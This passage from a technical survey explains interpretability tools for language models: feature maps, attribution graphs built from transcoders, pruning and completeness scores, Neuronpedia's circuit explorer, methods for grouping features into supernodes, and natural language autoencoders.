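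In one case, two features for music albums were each other's true nearest neighbours, but the UMAP map placed them apart. The graph put them in the same node. Another node contained sugar, honey and bee, which makes sense as a link between food and animals. The graph is the better guide to which features are close together, because a shared node reflects the original distances and a gap on a UMAP map may not.

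In the graph's default "anchored" layout, each node still takes its position from the UMAP map, so the empty space between nodes is no more meaningful than in the map itself. The graph also depends on the size of the balls. Yan and colleagues noticed that UMAP showed two large clusters in the middle layers while the graph showed many small ones, and they took this as a sign of more varied specialisation. But the limit of five features per node could have produced some of the small clusters by itself, since smaller balls overlap less.

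They also traced a path through the graph from computer science to mathematics and suggested that it shows how the model connects the two fields. The path shows that each step overlaps with the next, but a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two subjects, and they did not test whether Gemma uses those connections. Like the Google map, the tool depends on labels. It uses them to choose which features to display, so its picture of foxes includes Fox News.

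## How does an attribution-graph explorer work?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Suppose a model completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". In the graph, an arrow runs from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature if the first helped to activate the second. Another runs from the Texas feature to "Austin" if the Texas feature raised that word's score. A search for the model's active features might list the Texas feature too, but it wouldn't show what activated it or which later features it affected.

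*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method for building these graphs and an interface for exploring them. Two months later Anthropic released an open-source version, and anyone can now make a graph on Neuronpedia by typing in a prompt.

### Replacing the model's layers

SAE features are hard to connect with arrows because each SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, and MLP blocks with nonlinear neurons lie between those points. The effect of a Dallas feature on a Texas feature in a later layer would therefore depend on what else was active.

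A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP block. It reads the block's input and predicts the block's output, using a few active features from a large set. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues preferred, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

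Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations in layer $\ell'$, and $\mathbf{W}_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the directions those features write to layer $\ell$.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it no longer shows the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is less accurate.

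Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with transcoders gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. To avoid trivial prompts, the researchers had picked ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. A graph of a model that disagrees with the original this often wouldn't be much use.

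For each prompt, the researchers therefore make a corrected copy, called the local replacement model. They measure how far each transcoder's output is from the real MLP output and add the difference back. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the model's rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Because the copy is built to match, the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

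### How influence becomes an arrow

With the attention patterns fixed and transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, everything between two features is linear. For per-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the arrow from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \times \left(\mathbf{d}_s^{\top}\,\mathbf{J}_{s\to t}\,\mathbf{e}_t\right)$$

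where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the list of weights with which the target reads the residual stream. The matrix $\mathbf{J}_{s\to t}$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention carry information from one to the other. For a cross-layer transcoder, the software adds up one such term for each layer that the source writes to before the target.

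Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and direction (1, 2, 0), and a Texas feature in a later layer on the same token has reading weights (0.5, 1, 0). If the residual stream carries the Dallas feature's output unchanged, the arrow from Dallas to Texas has a strength of 4 × (0.5 + 2) = 10. If the Texas feature were on a later token, and the only link were an attention head that copied 30% of the vector across, the strength would be 3.

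The values on a feature's incoming arrows add up to its input before the activation threshold is applied. If the Texas feature also received 3 from a feature for "state" and −1 from elsewhere, its total would be 12, and a reader could see how much each source contributed.

Some of the influence in the graph usually comes from error nodes. These represent the part of each MLP block's output that the transcoder failed to predict, which the local replacement model adds back as a correction. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. The other nodes are features, prompt tokens and possible next tokens.

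### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software keeps only those that matter most for the output. It first ignores the signs of the arrows and rescales them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If $\mathbf{A}$ is the table of rescaled strengths, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{A})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

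The first term covers single arrows, the second covers paths of two arrows, and so on.

For example, say "Austin" gets 60% of its input from Texas, 25% directly from Dallas and 15% from an error node. Texas gets 90% from Dallas and 10% from another error node. Dallas's direct influence on "Austin" is 0.25 and its indirect influence through Texas is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, for a total of 0.79.

The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the possible next tokens, weighted by how likely each token is, and keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the arrows that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand and that they are arbitrary. The ranking ignores whether influence is positive or negative, so a feature can survive pruning because it pushed strongly against the answer.

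Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes. The table shows how different pruning thresholds affect one graph, made from a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. Completeness, explained in the next part, measures how much of the computation the graph accounts for.

| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
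| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far more readable, but the hidden nodes now count as errors, and a user who sees only the smaller graph could easily forget them.

### Two scores for what a graph leaves out

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. The replacement score is the share of influence reaching the output that starts at the prompt instead of at an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

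In the made-up Dallas graph, the replacement score is 0.79. For completeness, "Austin" gets 85% of its input from features, Texas gets 90%, and the Dallas feature gets all of its input from the word "Dallas". Their influences on the output are 1, 0.6 and 0.79, so the completeness score is

$$\frac{1\times0.85 + 0.6\times0.9 + 0.79\times1}{1+0.6+0.79} \approx 0.91$$

Completeness is the more lenient measure because an error early in a path counts against it only once, whereas the replacement score loses everything that follows from the error. For example, on a prompt about patent examiners being available by telephone, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37.

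A graph can have a high score and still be unreadable. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons and notes that using all of them gives a perfect replacement score of 1.0, since nothing is left over. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. The one with the worst reconstructions had the second-best replacement score because it used more features per token (452). Comparing scores is therefore fair only between graphs with a similar number of active features.

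When the number of active units is similar, transcoders don't always beat neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested graphs on 30 prompts, with roughly 10 to 100 units active per token. The Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but a second type of transcoder didn't.

### What the user sees and does

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source library behind Neuronpedia's explorer. A user types a prompt and clicks a button, and the graph appears a few seconds later. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025, about two weeks after the launch.

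The main panel shows the whole graph, with the prompt's tokens running from left to right and the model's layers from bottom to top. For example, a feature for Texas that is active on the word "Dallas" in layer 16 appears above that word, a little over halfway up Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. The possible next tokens are at the top. A slider controls how much of the graph the software prunes.

Clicking a node fills two other panels. One lists the nodes that contributed most to it and those it affected most, so a user can start from "Austin" and work backwards one arrow at a time. The other shows the feature's page, with its top-activating examples and logit effects. Users can write their own labels there. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

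Users can pin nodes that seem important. Pinned nodes appear in a fourth panel as a smaller graph with its own arrows, and users can group similar nodes there into a supernode. The web address stores the whole arrangement, so users can share a finished graph by sending a link.

Neuronpedia also calculates versions of the two scores for this smaller graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that these count only the features that the user has grouped. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own simplified diagrams because they leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. A user's graph may score low for the same reason, or because the user has missed something.

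The last step is to test the graph. The user chooses a feature or supernode, turns it up or down, and reruns the model. Lin (2025) announced this control in August 2025 in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. The control also works with features that aren't in the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* opens with a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the annotated version that Hanna and colleagues link to, the Texas supernode contains six features from layers 4 to 20, all active on the word "Dallas". Another supernode, on the final word "is", contains features for capital cities. One of these, in layer 21, used to have a label that mixed locations, political words and code. Neuronpedia then had a language model look at the tokens the feature promotes as well as its strongest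 examples, and the new label was "cities".

In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint assessment of the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues include a graph for the other wording, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Gemma first activated Texas features and then features that promote "Austin", but the graph also had shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so a model could plausibly learn to connect them directly.

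A model that relied on the shortcut might name Austin without working out which state Dallas is in, but one that relied on the Texas route should give a different capital if someone changed the state.

Hanna and colleagues tried changing it. They multiplied the Texas features on "Dallas" by −4 and set California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. They applied both changes in layers 16 to 21. Gemma's next-token probabilities changed as follows:

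| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44% | 9% |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 30% |
| San | not in the top five | 11% |

This is good evidence that Gemma can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. It doesn't show how much of the original 44% came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because multiplying by −4 removes the Texas route and also pushes the model away from Texas. Setting the features to zero would compare the two routes better, although Ameisen and colleagues often found that doing so had little effect, perhaps because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

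In Lin's tests on the Neuronpedia graph, suppressing the "capital" supernode made Gemma answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" supernode made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Each change damaged one step and left the other working, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Lin calls the results "pretty strong evidence" for the proposed path, but not proof.

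### Do the arrows hold up in the original model?

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, if a graph has an arrow from A to B and the researcher suppresses A while keeping attention fixed, B will almost certainly fall, because the arrow's strength came from the same linear calculation. It is more informative to check whether the change carries on from B to C and then to the output, as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

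A broader test covered every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The researchers removed each feature from the original model and compared the changes in later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which, though the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative.

When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer after that, and the sizes of the effects diverged greatly. Larger dictionaries matched the original model slightly less well, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. A single arrow between nearby layers is therefore more reliable than a long chain of arrows,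 which needs testing before a user relies on it.

Anyone testing an attribution graph needs to use the original model, since the graph will naturally match the replacement model that produced it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to the image generator FLUX.1, checks that each graph's sums add up and that the links between pairs of features hold in the original model.

### Where the graphs fall short

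A graph describes how the model processed one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace", the record a programmer gets from running a program once. The Dallas graph shows how Gemma found one capital, but not how it stores facts about capitals in general. The researchers see graphs as a source of hypotheses, much like the records of finch beaks that preceded the theory of evolution.

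Tracing a single prompt can miss much of how a model works, as an addition example shows. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later Anthropic model, worked out 36 + 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, and another worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but taking the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 instead should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the two paths don't explain everything.

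Other researchers, looking at many sums at once, found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix, like a coiled spring. Numbers get larger along the coil, and the position around it tracks repeating patterns such as the last digit. The model can then add numbers by combining angles. The graph instead shows separate "lookup table" features, one for each type of sum. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes because they are trained to preserve the information but not its geometry. The graph may predict the answer to each sum correctly and still give a misleading picture of how the model represents numbers.

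The same problem makes some results hard to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as one for "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models combine several rough rules or the transcoder has split one good rule into pieces.

A standard graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names switch off, and it answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features that were active in at least one of the two.

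Sometimes error nodes prevent a user from tracing an output back to its cause. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware, which Claude refused. They couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Transcoders probably predict badly on text so unlike their training data, which is a problem for anyone studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important paths.

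### Adding attention

Fixing the attention patterns makes the arrows easy to calculate, but it also hides why the model attended to one word instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and gave three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer, because that happened in the calculation of the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

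An attention head makes this decision by comparing the current position with each earlier one. If the activations at both positions are sums of features, the comparison also breaks down into a sum, this time over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(q)\,f_j(k)\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{d}_j\right)$$

$q$ is the current position, $k$ is the earlier one, and $\mathbf{M}$ is a matrix of the head's learned weights. The number of feature pairs is a problem, because 100 active features at each position give a single head 10,000 pairs for every two tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) brought this kind of explanation into attribution graphs.

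OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, also replaced the attention blocks. Its low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP block. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports the team's earlier test of Lorsa combined with transcoders on a two-layer model. The test produced a clear graph for induction, which means repeating what followed a word the last time it appeared. There was little else to study in such a small model.

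Since April 2026, Neuronpedia has supported these graphs for a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, attention features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Clicking a triangle lists the features, and pairs of features, that made the model attend from one position to another. In a Dallas graph, a user could ask why the final word drew on "Dallas" at all, which the original explorer can't show. Lin and colleagues show a new version of that graph, but it comes from Qwen instead of Gemma, so any differences from the original could be due to the change of model.

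Another way to reduce the number of pairs is to train the model to use less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared ten graphs before and after. The retrained model needed about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions and less than a third as many heads to account for 90% of the attention effects. The graphs are simpler partly because the model has changed, so they are less useful for understanding how the original GPT-2 works.

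## How are graph nodes grouped into supernodes, and does the grouping hold up?

Attribution graphs are usually too large to read one feature at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing a short factual prompt routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. To make a graph readable, people choose the features that seem important, group those that seem to mean the same thing into supernodes, and name each supernode. The finished diagram may have fewer than ten supernodes, and it is often the only version other people look at.

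Annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take one person six months to a year of full-time work. Three recent projects have tried to automate the job, which is difficult because it requires so much judgement.

### What a person has to decide

Patel and colleagues describe six features from Gemma's graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is":

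| Feature | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | "Dallas" and, more weakly, Texas and its counties | not listed |
| Texas | "Texas" and places in Texas | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" |
| Cities | major cities, often in lists | "Seattle", "Chicago", "London" |
| Say a capital city | words such as "in" and "the" before a place name | "Washington", "Beijing" |
| Capital (economics) | "capital" in texts about finance | not listed |
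| Say "governor" | names of states and the word "State" | "governor" |

An annotator first has to decide which features to keep. The economics feature responds to the word "capital", but in the wrong sense. Someone explaining how Gemma reaches "Austin" would probably leave it out, while someone studying Gemma's mistakes might keep it in case it contributes to a wrong answer. The "governor" feature could be a sign that Gemma represents the prompt as a question about a state, or just a side effect of the word "state".

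The annotator also has to decide which differences to ignore. They could put the cities feature with the Dallas feature in a group called "cities". They could equally put it with the capital-city feature, since both promote the names of cities.

The names given to groups also matter. Ameisen and colleagues use "say X" for features that push the model to produce X, so "say a capital city" is a claim about what a group does, while "capital cities" describes only its subject. On a prompt asking which season comes after spring, a human annotator named one group after seasons and times of year, whereas Patel and colleagues' software produced a group called "say summer", which implies that the model has already selected its answer.

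### One feature, two stories

Suppose three features are active on the word "Dallas" and raise the score of "Austin" by 10 in total. (The features and numbers are invented.)

| Strongest examples | Effect on "Austin" | Anna's group | Ben's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Dallas" | +2 | Dallas | Dallas |
| Dallas, Houston and other Texas cities | +5 | Dallas | Texas |
| The word "Texas" | +3 | Texas | Texas |

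Anna puts the Texas-cities feature with Dallas because both respond to the names of cities. Her Dallas supernode provides 7 of the 10 points, so she concludes that the model mostly goes straight from the city to the capital. Ben puts the same feature with Texas because those cities are all in Texas. His Texas supernode provides 8 of the 10 points, so he concludes that the model works out the state first.

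The grouping also changes which arrows are visible. If the Dallas feature activates the Texas-cities feature, Anna's diagram hides that arrow inside a box. In Ben's diagram, the arrow runs from Dallas to Texas and looks like a step of reasoning.

Switching off the groups wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the score for "Austin" would fall sharply whether Anna removed her Dallas group or Ben removed his Texas group. They would learn more by running the model on "The capital of Texas is". If the disputed feature is still active on that prompt, which contains no city, Ben's grouping looks better.

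### Three ways to automate the grouping

Probe Prompting, which Birardi and Paulo revised in June 2026 after a first version in November 2025, uses this kind of test. It takes a graph of Gemma 2 2B built with cross-layer transcoders and works in four steps:

1. A language model writes four or five test prompts about the concepts in the original, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
2. The software records where each feature responds most strongly in each test prompt.
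3. Fixed rules give the feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the test prompts is a detector for that word. One that peaks on words like "is" and "the", in layer 7 or later, is a "say X" feature. Other rules pick out broader concepts and relationships.
4. The software names the feature after the content word it responds to or, for a "say X" feature, after a content word nearby. Features with the same role and name become a supernode.

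For the Dallas prompt, this method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A human annotator's version of the graph has just over 20 features in five supernodes.

The exact thresholds seem to matter little, since moving any of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The names are less reliable. One feature peaks on "is" in the original prompt. The software calls it "Say (capital)" because its strongest response in the test prompts, about 63, is on "the" just before "capital". But the feature also responds at 26 to "is" before "Austin" and at about 20 to "the" before "seat of government", so "Say a seat of government" would fit at least as well.

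Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by their causes and effects. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the software calculates an "attribution profile" with two parts: how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the scores of the five likeliest next tokens. If two neurons' input profiles have a cosine similarity of $a$ and their output profiles have a cosine similarity of $b$, their overall similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean:

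$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The software counts negative values of $a$ or $b$ as zero, so two neurons that both react to "Dallas" but push the answer in opposite directions have a similarity of zero. It averages the results over many prompts and then applies spectral clustering, which divides the neurons into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Language models write the descriptions.

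The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for a set of questions about state capitals. Almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, whereas about 10% did with k-means, a standard clustering method. The clusters weren't very distinct, though. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.19.

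Patel and colleagues took a much simpler approach and asked a language model to group the features. GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, adds the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

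GPT-5 mini isn't given the arrows, or the layer and token each feature belongs to. It does get pages of instructions, which reflect the researchers' judgement. The instructions tell it to ignore punctuation and grammar, to keep "say Texas" apart from "Texas", and to drop any group with no clear connection to the prompt's "reasoning chain" or the predicted output. That last rule makes the diagrams easier to read, but also more likely to look like a chain of reasoning, whether or not the model being studied used one.

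### Does an intervention confirm a group's name?

All three projects tested their groups by changing the model's activations. Birardi and Paulo ran the most extensive tests. They suppressed the groups for one state and turned up those for another to see whether Gemma would name the second state's capital, as in Hanna and colleagues' Texas-to-California test. They ran similar swaps for book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

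As one comparison, they used random features, matched for number and layer, from outside the relevant groups. As another, they used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of name. The table shows how often each method produced the intended answer:

| Subject | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
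| Authors | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The named groups clearly carry information about the right answers, except perhaps in painting, where the comparison with influential features covered only 56 pairs and the difference could be chance. But the first column shows the best result for each pair across seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths. With all the groups at one fixed strength, the success rates were 31.4%, 6.7%, 23.5% and 4.4%. The random features also got several attempts per pair, so extra attempts can't explain most of the gap between them and the named groups.

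The researchers changed the most influential features only as a single set, and this made a large difference. In an earlier version of the test, with Dallas as the target, they sorted the 200 most influential features into groups using Probe Prompting's labels and tried the same combinations of groups. The swap then worked for 82% of the other states, compared with 2% when they changed all 200 features together. The labels therefore seem useful mainly for choosing which influential features to change. For example, leaving out the city's group usually helped.

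Suppressing the original answer is, by itself, much weaker evidence that a supernode is named correctly. Random features removed the original answer in 83% of the state swaps, not far below the 93% for named groups. For authors, founders and painters, random features removed it more often than the named groups did. A researcher who switches off a "Texas" supernode and sees "Austin" disappear learns little about whether "Texas" is the right name.

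Failed swaps can be more informative than successful ones. When Birardi and Paulo turned up the "Kansas" features, Gemma sometimes named Hutchinson, another Kansas city, instead of the capital, Topeka. They suggest that the group represents cities in Kansas. In another test, turning up the "company" group for Oculus led Gemma to name the company's virtual-reality headset, the Rift, instead of its founder. The group seems to have represented the product more than the company.

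Arora and colleagues tested their clusters on a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user is in a hurry, has five pills left and can't remember which to take next. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. The researchers then switched off or doubled one cluster at a time:

| Cluster | Harmful answers when off | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
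| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

"Pills safety redirect" fits its name, because harmful answers became much more common without it. Two of the other names are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated Llama's harmful answers and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what the names suggest. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call the "urgent medication reminders" cluster "medical pronouns", and they suspect that it really handles following instructions in general. The results in the table would fit all three descriptions.

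All five clusters affect the model's behaviour, so someone could use them to control it whatever the clusters are called. But an intervention supports a cluster's name only if it produces a result we would expect from that name and not from other plausible ones. ADAG passed a test like this on the Dallas question. Switching off a cluster called "capital city first token" changed Llama's answer from "Austin" to "Texas", just as suppressing the "capital" supernode had done in Gemma.

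The same graph can't show how Llama got from Dallas to Texas, because ADAG put the relevant neurons into a single cluster called "Dallas Texas". Anna and Ben disagree about this boundary between city and state. Switching off the cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, but that doesn't show whether the city or the state was responsible.

### Are human groupings the right standard?

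The three papers use different measures to compare their software with people. Birardi and Paulo measured how well groups work in swaps. With Dallas as the target, their software's groups succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states, and a human annotator's groups succeeded for 38. The human groups used an average of four features at a time, compared with about 97 for the software. When the researchers shuffled the names of the human groups, none of the swaps worked. This is good evidence for the human names, but it comes from a single graph, and the software always chose which features to suppress for the original state.

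Arora and colleagues took eight groups that people had already made and compared software's descriptions of them with an expert's. They scored each description by how well a language model could predict the group's behaviour from it. The software's descriptions scored about the same as the expert's for what activates a group (0.77 versus 0.78) and higher for its effects (0.81 versus 0.65). However, each of the software's descriptions was the best of 20 attempts, and the experiment did not test whether the software would have chosen the same groups.

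Patel and colleagues tested whether a language model could match features to their groups. Given a description of a group and ten features, the model had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for human groups in 15 graphs and 81–83% of the time for automatic groups of similar size. But GPT-5 mini forms the automatic groups by comparing feature descriptions, which is also how the test works. A person may group two features with quite different descriptions because they do the same job in the graph, and this would lower the human groups' score. In a second test, which used example texts instead of feature descriptions, human and automatic groups scored about the same.

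A high score on these tests doesn't mean that a grouping explains anything, as Patel and colleagues found when they tried addition. In graphs for about 200 sums, their software produced 1,885 groups, and only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism, such as estimating the size of the answer. Most were named after symbols in the sum, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the test of finding the right feature.

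Researchers can instead check whether the software finds a step they already expect. Patel and colleagues' software found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. Doubling these groups made the correct answer more likely, and removing them made it less likely. This is a strong result, though the task was easy for GPT-5 mini, which is given the question and Gemma's most likely answers and can surely supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Patel and colleagues also seem to have written the instructions with such prompts in mind, since one of their examples of a group to delete is "containment verb".

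None of the three papers reports how often two people group the same graph the same way. If experts often disagree, as Anna and Ben do, comparing a grouping with one expert's is a poor way to judge it. A fairer test of any grouping, human or automatic, would be whether someone who sees only the finished diagram can predict what the model does when the prompt or a supernode changes.

Supernode names may also depend on the prompt more than readers realise. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, California, and found that fifteen features in the Dallas graph's "Say (Austin)" supernode were in "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. They reasonably treat this as a sensible change of role. But a feature that helps with both answers probably promotes state capitals in general, and someone who read only the Dallas graph would think it was specific to Austin.

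### Searching a thousand graphs

Because annotation is cheap, researchers can search many graphs for interesting ones instead of choosing a prompt in advance. Patel and colleagues collected 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, avoiding those where the next word was too predictable, and had their software annotate a graph for each. At 3–6 cents a graph, the grouping would have cost roughly $30–60. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then rated the graphs for things like hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to inspect themselves and found two interesting.

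In one example, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma's next word was "Fork". The graph contained several groups related to rivers, though the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that roads often follow rivers, so the river features made "Fork" more likely without any plan for the words after it. A first test would be to turn up features for railways or coastlines instead and see how the sentence continues.

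The other graph was for an unfinished sentence about which Academy Award the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won. It had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other award categories, which suggests that Gemma was representing several possible endings at once.

Finding two interesting graphs out of ten made a few hours' reading worthwhile, but it doesn't show how common such graphs are, because nobody checked the other 990. The search can also find only what the groups' names reveal. If the passages had been sums, the software would have labelled the digits and plus signs, and GPT-5.4 would have had little reason to pick out any of the graphs.

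## Can written readouts or AI agents do the browsing instead?

Software can now label and group features, but the user still has to interpret a list or a diagram. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that give the user words instead. A natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs about one activation, and the Jacobian lens lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to output. Other researchers have built AI agents that search a dictionary, form a hypothesis about a feature and test it, as a person would in a feature browser.

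### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, like an SAE, but the compressed version is English text instead of a list of active features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made theirs from two copies of the model they wanted to study:

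1. The verbalizer gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only this text and produces a new activation.
3. The software measures how far the new activation is from the original. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to small errors, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them.

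The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

$\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the score is 0.75. Anthropic's NLAs reached scores of 0.6–0.8.

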